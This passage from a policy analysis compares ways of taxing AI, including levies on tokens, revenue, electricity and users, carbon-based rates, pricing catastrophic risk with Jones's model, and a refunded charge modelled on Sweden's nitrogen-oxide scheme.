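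But someone would have to establish why the accountants left. A firm could wait for people to retire and not replace them, or blame layoffs on a bad year. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, has co-introduced another bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs. Those reports could supply some of the evidence, although employers would be less willing to attribute layoffs to AI if doing so raised their taxes.

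### Electricity

H.R. 10102, which Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced in August 2026, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Leddy reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that these data centres use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe $8.76 million.

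Utilities already meter electricity, and the size of a kilowatt-hour is much harder for companies to dispute than the size of a token. The most obvious gap in utility metering is power that a data centre generates itself. If the law taxed only the electricity that utilities delivered, an operator could avoid the tax by installing gas turbines on its own land, and these might pollute more than the grid. The law should therefore tax all the electricity a data centre uses, whatever its source.

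An electricity tax targets AI much less precisely, because the same building may train a language model, process bank payments and store family photographs. This is a serious problem if the aim is to make AI companies pay for lost jobs, but not if it is to relieve the grid, which a bank's computers strain as much as an AI company's do. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing data centres' energy use partly to address the inequality that AI may cause, but electricity use is only loosely related to the number of workers a model replaces.

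The tax rewards efficient chips and better cooling. It gives operators no reason to switch from coal to solar power, because every kilowatt-hour is taxed at the same one cent. It could also lead operators in dry regions to use more water, because cooling a building by evaporating water generally takes less electricity than chilling the air.

The electricity tax that Virginia's lawmakers approved has the same kind of base, but an operator can avoid it by building in a neighboring state. Doing so would not avoid the charge under H.R. 10102.

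### Four charges on two developers

The proposals differ most in how they treat cheap models. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a year from selling tokens. One charges $10 per million tokens and uses 2 kilowatt-hours to process them. The other has a smaller model, charges 50 cents per million and uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
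| Electricity used | 200 million kWh | 400 million kWh |
| Cuban's levy, at the full 50 cents per million tokens | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Amodei's 3 percent of revenue | $30 million | $30 million |
| H.R. 10044, at its starting rates | $30 million | $30 million |
| H.R. 10102, at 1 cent per kWh | $2 million | $4 million |

Cuban's levy would equal the cheap developer's entire revenue, so the developer would have to double its price or close. The electricity tax would hardly affect either company.

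### Users

A government could also charge by the number of people who use a service. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU pay an annual fee to cover the European Commission's cost of supervising them. Each service's share depends on its number of users, and no provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

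Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a type of general legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. Because the court objected to the legal form rather than the amount, it left the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the form.

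The rulings matter for any charge on volume because the definition of a user, a token or a FLOP can change a company's bill as much as the rate does, and companies will go to court over it. A legislature that sets the rate but leaves the counting rule to an agency may have decided only half of what determines the bill. Rules on delegation differ between countries, but it is safer to put at least the main definitions in the law itself.

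The cap on the fee would be a serious weakness if a government copied it for AI. The cap depends on profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta complained that this left other companies to pay a disproportionate share. With the same cap, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay nothing for their own supervision while they were unprofitable, even though few companies would make more work for an AI regulator. A cap based on revenue would avoid this problem.

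Counting users is also harder for AI than for social networks. A developer may sell access to a travel agency whose chatbot serves a million people, but see only one customer. One engineer may run hundreds of AI agents at once. Companies could lower the count by closing inactive accounts or letting several people share an account.

A charge per user discourages companies from serving people who use little. If the charge were $1 a month, a provider would owe as much for someone who asks three questions as for someone who runs agents all day, so it would have good reason to end free access for the first. The charge would do almost nothing to reduce heavy or dangerous use. It suits only small fees that pay for oversight, where the amount per user is too low to affect anyone's behaviour.

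### The objection to taxing what businesses use

Economists have a more basic objection to charges on computation, tokens and electricity, because businesses buy these things to make other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971) that if a government can tax everything households buy and sell, and companies have no untaxed profits, it should raise its money from those household transactions and not tax sales between companies.

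Suppose an accounting firm can prepare a tax return with $10 of AI or $10.50 of a clerk's time, so it uses AI. A 10 percent tax on AI raises the cost of that method to $11, and the firm switches to the clerk. Preparing the return now takes $10.50 of resources instead of $10, and the government collects nothing from the tax. If the government instead taxed the price that customers pay for the return, the firm would keep using the cheaper method and the government would collect revenue.

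Such taxes can also accumulate when companies buy from one another. Suppose a data centre sells $40 of computing to a cloud company, which sells it to a developer for $60, and the developer sells the finished service for $100. A 3 percent tax on every sale would raise $1.20 + $1.80 + $3, or $6. A single company that did all three jobs would owe $3. The tax would therefore favour the largest companies, which can do everything themselves. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases.

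Albrecht considers a tax on computation about as bad as a tax can be, because computation is used in everything from drug discovery to fraud detection, and because the tax discourages investment and could raise little money. He would rather tax consumption, since that does not require anyone to decide what counts as AI.

In *The future of tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) distinguish taxes on hardware from taxes on services. They compare a tax on chips or robots, which falls on the equipment that produces things, to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A tax on tokens or on a delivery robot's services can work like an ordinary sales tax if it applies only to the final customer. They would tax a consumer's chatbot but not an AI system in a factory or a laboratory. Irwin and colleagues took their exemption for businesses from this work.

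The case for taxing computation also depends on timing. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so taxes on consumption can pay for public services. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources, for instance by building more data centres, and taxes on human consumption no longer reach most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would tax computation and other AI capital only in the second stage. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

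### The reply from those who want to correct a harm

Diamond and Mirrlees's result assumes that production harms no outsiders. Suppose each tax return prepared with AI does $1 of harm to other people. Its real cost is then $11, more than the clerk's $10.50, but without a tax the firm still chooses AI. A $1 charge would make the firm switch to the clerk and save society 50 cents, although the same switch wasted 50 cents when AI did no harm.

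Korinek and Lockwood do not dispute this. They set aside taxes meant to change behaviour, and they list taxing harmful side effects among the standard lessons of tax theory. Their comparison with steel also suits taxes meant to raise revenue better than taxes meant to reduce harm. A nineteenth-century government worried about smoke would have had good reason to tax coal, even though factories depended on it.

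If a charge is meant to correct a harm that businesses cause, exempting businesses defeats its purpose. But this justifies only a charge that roughly matches the harm. If preparing a return with AI did 10 cents of harm, its real cost would be $10.10, and a $1 charge would again push the firm towards the more expensive method. The objection to charging businesses is therefore much stronger against charges on volume than against charges on harm, because a single rate per token or per FLOP is bound to be too high for many harmless uses.

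Albrecht says computation may benefit outsiders, because companies learn from one another and other industries build on the results. In that case, a subsidy might be better than a tax. He doubts that anyone knows enough to set one, and he is equally sceptical of claims about harm. Any such benefit has to be subtracted from a charge on volume. If a unit of computation did $1 of harm and 60 cents of good to outsiders, the charge should be 40 cents. A charge on harm could stay at the full $1, and the government could reward the benefit separately, for example by funding open research.

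Casar replies that slower adoption of AI by large companies is partly an advantage, since it gives workers more time to adapt. He also argues that employers pay payroll tax on a worker but not on a machine, which amounts to a tax break for automation. Suppose 80 cents of the clerk's $10.50 is payroll tax. Without any tax, the clerk would cost $9.70, and the firm would choose him over $10 of AI.

Whether that choice would be better for society depends on what happens to the clerk. If he can find another job that uses his time equally well, his work is worth $10.50 elsewhere and the firm is right to use AI. If he stays unemployed, his time is worth less than that, and the payroll tax has led the firm to replace him too readily. Even then, a token tax is an indirect remedy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Albrecht cites with approval, would directly correct the imbalance between taxes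 on workers and machines, and ITEP suggests doing so by changing how quickly companies can deduct equipment costs.

### The units compared

| Unit | Who holds the records | What the law counts | How a company could lower its bill without reducing harm | What the charge discourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Developers and cloud companies | Operations in training, and perhaps in use | Split runs, understate how hard the chips worked, train abroad | Large training runs and experiments |
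| Tokens | AI providers | Text read, written or both | Use longer tokens, hide reasoning tokens, run models privately | Long answers, long reasoning and, with a fixed sum, cheap models |
| Revenue | Companies' accountants and auditors | Sales of AI services | Bundle AI with other products, sell cheaply to a subsidiary | Selling AI, as opposed to using it privately or giving it away |
| Electricity | Utilities and data-centre operators | Kilowatt-hours | Generate power on site if the law counts only deliveries, use more water for cooling | All computing in data centres, whatever it is for |
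| Users | AI providers | People or accounts active each month | Close inactive accounts, let people share accounts | Free access for people who use little |

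## Setting the rate

Once a government has chosen a unit, it has to decide how much to charge for each one, starting from the damage that an average unit does. Calculating that damage takes a few lines of arithmetic for carbon and even fewer for catastrophic risk, but nobody knows which numbers to use for catastrophic risk.

### The carbon from a chatbot's answer

In 2025 OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion queries a day. *AI Cap-and-Trade* assumes that each one takes 0.34 watt-hours, which adds up to 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Generating a kilowatt-hour in the United States releases about 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide, so the queries cause about 312 tonnes of emissions a day. If each tonne does $200 of damage, the damage is about $62,000 a day, or 0.0025 cents a query.

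For someone who asks 100 questions a day, the charge would come to about 91 cents a year. Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon vary widely, but even at $1,000 a tonne the charge would be only 0.0125 cents a query. The calculation leaves out training, and a model that reasons at length can use far more than 0.34 watt-hours a query. Unlike a fixed sum per query, a charge on electricity or carbon would cover both.

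Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, proposes a uniform carbon tax on AI and argues that it would not deter development. *AI Cap-and-Trade* puts the average query and answer at 750 tokens, so the tax would be about 3 cents per million tokens. That is a third of 1 percent of the price of a model that costs $10 per million, which supports Jiang's argument. At its maximum of 50 cents per million tokens, Mark Cuban's proposed levy would be about 15 times the carbon damage, so most of it would need another justification, such as strain on the power grid.

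### The IMF's rate for data centres

Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, economists at the International Monetary Fund, calculated a tax on electricity instead. In *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024), they set the rate for data centres at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents including the cost of local air pollution. They estimated that the tax could raise as much as $18 billion a year. At 5.2 cents, OpenAI would pay about $44,000 a day in tax on its queries, or 0.0018 cents per query.

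Hebous and Vernon (2023), in *Cryptocarbon*, explain the method, which they first applied to cryptocurrency mining:

*tax per kilowatt-hour = carbon price per tonne × tonnes of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour*

Crypto miners' electricity released about 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the carbon price was $75 a tonne, so the tax was 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $75 was the price that climate models suggested would keep global warming to 2°C, not an estimate of damage. This largely explains why the IMF's rate for data centres is lower than one based on $200 of damage per tonne. At 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, $200 a tonne gives 7.3 cents, and the IMF's 3.2 cents equals about $87 a tonne.

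The right rate also depends heavily on how a power station generates the electricity. Hebous and Vernon give these figures for a carbon price of $75 a tonne:

| Source of electricity | Tax per kWh, climate only | Tax per kWh, with air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7.7 cents | 16.5 cents |
| Natural gas | 3.3 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Half gas, half renewables | 1.7 cents | 2.4 cents |

A flat 5.2 cents would charge a data centre that runs on coal less than a third of what it should pay, and one that runs on half gas and half renewables more than twice what it should pay. *AI Cap-and-Trade* objects to the IMF's tax partly for this reason. The IMF economists would reduce the problem by giving credits to data centres that sign contracts to buy clean power. The credits would need careful rules, because if a data centre signs a contract with a solar farm that was already selling all its electricity,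 other customers may end up with more of the power from gas.

A government also has to decide whether to count damage outside its borders. The warming from a data centre in Ohio harms people in Nigeria and Bangladesh, who have no vote in the United States. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* proposes charging data centres for the damage to the whole world, and penalizing American companies that use foreign data centres whose carbon has no price. If a country suffered a tenth of the damage and counted only that, a $200 charge would fall to $20. If every country did the same, they would all charge far too little.

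### Where carbon already has a price

If power stations already pay for their carbon, they pass at least some of the cost on to data centres through the price of electricity. A special tax should then cover only the rest of the damage:

*tax per kilowatt-hour = (damage per tonne − existing carbon price) × tonnes per kilowatt-hour*

If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage and emitters already pay $75 for it, the tax on average American electricity would be 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7.3. If the government charged the full 7.3 cents, data centres would pay $275 per tonne, which is $75 more than the damage. They would then spend up to $275 to avoid emitting a tonne, while a steelworks paying only the existing $75 would not spend $80 to do the same.

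For this reason Hebous and Vernon consider an electricity tax on one industry a second-best policy. A carbon tax on everyone would replace it, and would also encourage power stations to burn less coal. But most of the world is far from having one. They cite an average carbon price of $18 a tonne, including existing fuel taxes, so in most places the electricity tax rate would need only a small reduction to avoid charging twice for the same emissions.

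The correction is larger if the existing price comes from a cap on total emissions, with allowances that companies can trade. An extra tax might lead data centres to use less electricity, but power stations would then need fewer allowances and could sell the spare ones to other polluters. Total emissions would stay the same unless the cap changed, so the government would do better to lower it.

### The price of a very small chance of disaster

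For catastrophic risk, the calculation is:

*charge = added chance of a catastrophe × loss if it happens*

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 694 million chip-hours. An index of completed rentals put the price at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so the run would cost about $1.9 billion. Rents for these chips had risen about 35 percent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so the same run would have cost roughly $1.4 billion then.

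Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so this is the value of preventing 10 million deaths. The charge then depends on how much the run adds to the chance of a catastrophe:

| Added risk | Charge | Compared with a $1.4 billion run | Compared with a $1.9 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $100 million | 7% | 5% |
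| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 71% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 7 times | 5 times |

The lowest charge would be an ordinary business expense, but the highest would stop almost any company from training the model. No test can yet distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-10,000 risk. The size of the loss is also uncertain. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, and even a one-in-a-million risk of that loss would justify a charge of $3.4 billion.

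### What Jones's valuation includes and leaves out

Jones (2025) values a life at the same $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a study of how much a country should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States.

People can't spend everything they have on safety, so Jones compares the value of a safer future with the value of consuming more today. The best level of spending satisfies:

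*share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

- **Effectiveness** is the percentage by which the risk falls if everyone spends 1 percent more on reducing it.
- **Risk** is the chance of extinction.
- **Value of life** is the value of a person's remaining life divided by what that person consumes in a year. For an average American, it is $10 million ÷ $56,000, or about 180.

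If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. Even on these cautious assumptions, the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

In Jones's main case, the danger comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best spending level falls to 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

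Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He compares these sums with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that would kill about 0.3 percent of people. The comparison makes large sums seem less strange, although Jones says there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

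How much to charge for a risk is a separate question from how much to spend on reducing it. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is tiny or if spending would hardly reduce it. But suppose a training run adds a one-in-a-million risk that no research can remove. The government should spend nothing on research to reduce it, but the run still does $100 million of expected harm. A charge of that amount would discourage the developer from going ahead unless the model was worth $100 million more than it cost.

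Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax could pay for some of that research, but probably not all of it. Even 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford business school article on Jones's work (Gilson 2026). That is 31 times what Cuban expected his levy to raise at first.

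Jones's main case leaves out future generations. If he adds one future generation as large as today's population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average adult today, the value at stake triples. A corrective charge would triple too, but the best level of spending rises only from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, because each further dollar does less good and takes away consumption that people value more.

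Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis calls for much more spending on prevention, even without counting future generations. Many people consider the loss of all future generations by far the worst part of extinction, but Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on this view because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A government could therefore leave out future generations when calculating the rate and treat the result as a minimum.

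The $10 million figure has other limits. It comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and they may feel differently about a risk of everyone dying at once. It also leaves out disasters in which people survive but permanently lose control over their own government. Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI, so his results don't show whether a particular training run is worth the danger.

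### When estimates are a hundredfold apart

If a government thought estimates of $100 million and $10 billion were equally likely to be right, a charge equal to the expected harm would be their average, about $5 billion, rather than $1 billion, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher. If it gave the higher estimate a 10 percent chance of being right, the charge would be $1.09 billion. At 1 percent, it would be $199 million. The rate depends almost entirely on the probability the government gives the most worrying estimate, and developers and their critics would fight over that probability.

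**A cost-recovery rate** avoids the argument by charging only for what the regulator spends:

*rate = regulator's budget ÷ total units charged*

If the regulator needed $200 million a year and the year's large training runs totalled 10^28 FLOP, a run of 10^27 FLOP would owe $20 million, or about 1 percent of its cost. That would equal the expected harm only if the run added a risk of one in 5 million, but a charge that only pays for oversight doesn't have to equal it. If most of the money went on testing models, a fee per model would match the regulator's costs better than a fee per FLOP.

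**A rate set to reach a target** doesn't require a value for the damage either. The government chooses a result and looks for the charge that will produce it, as the IMF economists did with the 2°C target. It therefore has to know how companies will respond. Hebous and Vernon estimated that crypto miners would use 0.88 percent less electricity if its price rose by 1 percent. Miners are unusually easy to predict, because they switch off their machines when electricity costs more than the coins are worth.

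AI developers are much harder to predict. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. To slow this to threefold, a government would need next year's largest run to be 40 percent smaller than it would otherwise be. If developers reduced their runs by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in cost, a charge of about 29 percent of the cost would be enough. If they reduced them by only half a percent, the charge would have to be about 178 percent. Companies racing each other might respond even less. The government could adjust the rate each year until it reached the target, but as training grew more efficient, smaller runs could still produce more dangerous models.

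Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, argues that a tax on use would at best delay AI a little unless it made up most of the cost of using a model. He would prefer a tax on training that rises faster than the size of the run. For example, if the charge grew with computation to the power of 1.5, it would be about 32 times as high for a run ten times as large. This makes sense if danger grows faster than computation does, but it also rewards developers for splitting their runs, because the total charge on two runs of half the size would be 29 percent lower than the charge on one large run.

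A limit on risk makes most sense for the highest risks, where too low a charge could be disastrous. Suppose a model would be worth $5 billion more to society than it costs to make, but could cause a loss of $100 trillion. It is worth training only if it adds less than a one in 20,000 chance of that loss. To enforce a limit at that level, the regulator needs to know only whether the risk is above or below it, not whether the right charge is $100 million or $1 billion.

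If the risk was really one in 10,000, a limit would prevent a run that does $5 billion more harm than good. A charge of $1.09 billion might not, since the developer could pay it and still make a profit. But if the regulator can't tell one in 10,000 from one in a million, it can't apply the limit reliably either. It would then have to decide whether forbidding a safe model is worse than allowing a dangerous one.

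### Keeping the rate up to date

A fixed charge per FLOP becomes a larger share of the cost as computation gets cheaper, and Cuban's levy would do the same as token prices fell. If the 10^27 FLOP run came to cost $190 million instead of $1.9 billion, a fixed charge of $100 million would go from 5 percent of the cost to 53 percent. A charge set at 5 percent of the cost would fall to about $10 million without any change in the law.

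Computation doesn't always get cheaper, though. Asianet Newsable reports that rents for Nvidia's H200 chips had risen 160 percent since January 2026, and rents for its newer B200 chips 120 percent. As rents rose, a fixed charge of $100 million on the 10^27 FLOP run would have fallen from 7 percent of the cost of renting H100s to 5 percent. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes companies that pay less per token while GPU rents have risen by 20 to 70 percent in a year. Both can happen if developers get more tokens from each hour of chip time. As a share of price, a fixed levy per token would then have risen in the same year that a fixed levy per FLOP fell.

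A government that wants a fixed sum to keep pace with prices can tie it to an index:

*new rate = original rate × current index ÷ original index*

A levy indexed to the average price of tokens would fall from 50 cents to 25 cents per million tokens if the average price fell from $10 to $5, so it would stay at 5 percent of that price. A tax on revenue needs no index and would take a smaller share of the price of cheap models. An indexed levy is more useful when a company runs a model for its own use, because there is no sale on which to calculate a percentage.

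Suitable indexes have begun to appear. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a daily average price per million tokens across several kinds of provider. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy introduced daily prices for renting four Nvidia chips in the United States, both per hour and per million tokens produced.

The choice of price index could change a developer's bill considerably. In one week, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and are not directly comparable. But if a law set the charge at 5 percent of a standard price, a developer would owe 29 percent more if that standard were the advertised price.

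An index may also track the wrong part of the market. Rental contracts for Nvidia's newest chips became 10 percent cheaper in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected blocks, which developers use for the biggest training runs. An index based mainly on small rentals could therefore reduce the charge on those runs just as they became more expensive. The companies that owe the charge might also supply some of the prices, and would gain from reporting low ones. Averaging prices over a year and using completed sales would make such misreporting harder.

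A price index suits a tax meant to raise revenue, but a corrective charge should depend on the harm. Hebous and Vernon make this point about electricity. A tax of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour might be 29 percent of what an American factory pays and 64 percent of what a crypto miner pays, but a kilowatt-hour from the same power station does the same damage in both places. Similarly, if a token becomes cheaper but displaces as much work as before, a charge for displacement should become a larger share of the token's price rather than fall with it.

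A government can tax carbon at a set rate per tonne, and the charge per prompt will then rise or fall with emissions. Google reduced its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade*. A carbon tax would have reduced its charge per prompt in the same proportion, while a fixed charge per prompt would have ended up more than 30 times too high.

If the charge is meant to address catastrophic risk, indexing it to the price of computation could move the rate in the wrong direction. If computation became 30 percent cheaper in a year, the index would reduce the charge per FLOP by 30 percent. But if training also became ten times as efficient, the government would have to raise the charge tenfold to collect the same amount for the same capability.

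## Combining the two bases and checking whether the charge works

If a government can count activity easily but needs a developer's help to measure harm, it can combine the two bases. It charges for each unit of activity as if that unit did a lot of harm, and lowers the bill of any developer that proves its units do less. Sweden has run a charge like this on nitrogen oxides from large boilers and turbines since 1992.

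### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides damage lungs and acidify lakes. How much a boiler releases depends on its temperature and air supply as well as its fuel, so the operator can't calculate it reliably from the fuel alone and needs a meter that runs all the time.

Sweden's *Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990) requires operators to pay 50 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides, up from 40 before 2008. Operators with an approved meter pay for the emissions it records. Those without one pay for an assumed 0.25 grams per megajoule of fuel, or 0.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour. That is about five times the 2024 plant average of 0.176 kilograms per megawatt-hour of energy, according to the Swedish EPA's yearly report on the charge, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). As Fullerton and colleagues point out, an operator without a meter is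 in effect paying a tax on fuel, because its actual emissions don't affect its bill.

The high assumed rate makes a meter worth buying. A boiler that produces 25 gigawatt-hours a year, the minimum for the charge, and turns nearly all its fuel into useful energy would owe about 1.1 million kronor a year without a meter. With a meter and average emissions, it would owe 220,000. *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that monitoring cost between 140,000 and 193,000 kronor per plant a year in the 1990s.

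Nearly every operator now measures its emissions. In 2024 the charge covered 288 plants with 415 boilers, turbines and engines. Operators paid on 11,453 tonnes, of which only 79 were calculated from the assumed rates. The operator of the unit with the highest recorded emissions per megawatt-hour had used the assumed rate all year.

The agency keeps about 2 percent of the money for its costs and returns nearly all the rest to the operators, in proportion to the useful energy they produce. In 2024 the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. A unit with average emissions paid 8.80 kronor and so almost broke even, while 113 cleaner units got back more than they paid.

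Sweden chose refunds partly because meters were too expensive for small boilers, and a plain tax on large boilers would have encouraged companies to run small ones instead. Refunds also reduced opposition from polluters, which made a high rate politically possible. France introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990 at about 1 percent of the Swedish rate, did not require continuous monitoring, and spent the money on subsidies for cleaner equipment. The French charge had no measurable effect on emissions.

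### How far emissions fell

In 1992 the Swedish plants released 407 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per gigawatt-hour. That rate fell by 40 percent within three years, had halved by 2007, and was 57 percent below its 1992 level by 2024. The share of plants that had taken some measure against nitrogen oxides rose from 7 percent in 1992 to 62 percent in 1993.

The charge doesn't account for all of this, because each plant had also had a legal emission limit since 1988. Höglund-Isaksson surveyed 114 plants about 162 measures they had taken by 1996. The operators would not have taken 47 percent of the measures without the charge. They took 22 percent mainly to meet the limits and the rest mainly for other reasons, such as saving money. A later comparison of 73 plants found emissions on average 40 percent below the legal limits, and plants with generous limits did about as well as plants with strict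 ones, so the limits alone are unlikely to explain the low emissions.

About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because operators achieved them by adjusting how the fuel burned. Without a meter, operators would have had difficulty working out which adjustments helped. Measurement may have a similar side benefit in AI, if developers discover inexpensive ways to make a model safer by testing it.

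Emissions per megawatt-hour have since stopped falling. They were 0.175 kilograms in 2014 and 0.176 in 2024. In its results for 2021, the Swedish EPA concluded that many companies no longer had enough reason to cut further. Inflation is one likely cause. It had reduced the real value of the 40-kronor rate by 28 percent by 2007, and the increase to 50 kronor restored it only to about 90 percent of its original value. A law that raised the rate with inflation every year would have prevented this loss of value.

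### Three developers, one of them untested

The same design could work for AI. Suppose three developers each sell 100 units. Independent assessors find that Developer A's units do $0.40 of harm each and Developer B's do $0.80. Developer C has not had its model assessed, so the government assumes $1.20. The charge is $1 per dollar of harm, and the government returns all the money in proportion to sales:

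| Developer | Harm per unit | Charge | Refund | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.40, measured | $40 | $80 | −$40 |
| B | $0.80, measured | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| C | $1.20, assumed | $120 | $80 | $40 |

If C's units really do $0.80 of harm each, an assessment would cut its charge by $40. The refund pool would also shrink, reducing C's refund by $13.33, so C would save $26.67 before paying for the assessment. C would therefore pay for an assessment that cost $10.

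But if C's units do $2 of harm each, C is better off staying untested. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, describe this approach as shifting the burden of proof, so that clean firms provide evidence and the regulator presumes that the rest are polluting. This works only if the assumed rate is higher than the harm per unit that almost any firm could do. Sweden could choose such a rate because engineers know roughly how dirty a boiler can be. For catastrophic risk, where reasonable estimates differ a hundredfold, the most dangerous developer might pay less at the assumed rate than it would if tested. Assessment would therefore have to be compulsory for models that could cause a catastrophe.

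A single high rate can also be too harsh on honest developers. In Sweden, an operator whose meter fails for up to 1,440 hours a year may pay one and a half times its normal measured rate for those hours, instead of the full assumed rate. An AI regulator could do the same when a developer updates its model. If A released a new version, it would pay for $0.60 of harm per unit until an assessor had tested the version. If the version were still untested after 60 days, A would pay for $1.20 per unit.

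Record-keeping rules need similar care. The Swedish EPA's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) discusses requiring operators to find out why a meter has stopped giving valid readings. An operator that could not find the reason might then have to pay the full assumed rate. The agency considers that disproportionate, so it proposes that operators record the reason only if they can determine it.

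Other governments have cut firms' bills for proving they took a particular step, rather than for achieving a measured result. Sweden taxes the sulphur in fuel but repays firms that show they have removed it from their exhaust. Germany cut its charge on waste water by 75 percent for firms that met set technology standards. Fullerton and colleagues say this made the German charge more like a way to enforce the standards. A discount for AI developers that install approved filters would work the same way.

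### What the refund does to sales and safety

With full refunds, the industry's net payment is zero, so the charge hardly raises the average price. In the example with three developers, A's costs fall by 40 cents a unit and C's rise by 40 cents. If each developer's sales fall by 20 units for every $1 added to its price, as before, about 8 units of sales move from C to A. Total sales stay at about 300, whereas without refunds they would fall to 252.

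How much this matters depends on whether developers can make their products safer. The table returns to the developer that could install a 30-cent safeguard, and assumes that it is one of many similar developers, each too small to affect the refund:

| | Charge on harm | Charge on harm with refund |
|---|---|---|
| Price increase | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| Units sold | 86 | 94 |
| Remaining harm | $34.40 | $37.60 |
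| Net gain | $34.90 | $33.30 |
| Net gain if developers add a 50-cent markup | $27.90 | $30.30 |
| Net gain if no safeguard exists | $10.00 | $0 |
| Government revenue | $34.40 | $0 |

The refund does little harm if the safeguard exists, and with a 50-cent markup it helps, because developers with market power already sell too little. It also gives customers less reason to move to foreign providers. But if no safeguard exists, the refund cancels the entire charge and the government's spending on measurement is wasted.

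In Sweden the effect on output was small. Sterner and Höglund estimated that a plain tax at the Swedish rate would have reduced output by only 2 to 3 percent, and Höglund-Isaksson attributed about 3 percent of the scheme's total cost to the refund's effect on the plants' output. Monitoring accounted for 20 percent of the cost. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020), in *Refunding Emission Payments*, find that refunds based on output require a higher rate than a plain tax to cut emissions by the same amount, because companies have less reason to reduce sales.

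The refund also weakens the incentive to be safe if a few companies dominate the market. A company that reduces its harm shrinks the pool of money from which its own refund comes, so:

*saving per dollar of harm prevented = rate × (1 − market share)*

The largest owner of Swedish plants has never produced more than 12 percent of the energy, so it has always kept at least 88 percent of the incentive. Each of the three developers would keep only 67 percent, but the safeguard would still be worth installing because it would save a developer $40 and cost $30. A developer with more than half of all sales would save less than $30, so it would leave the safeguard out.

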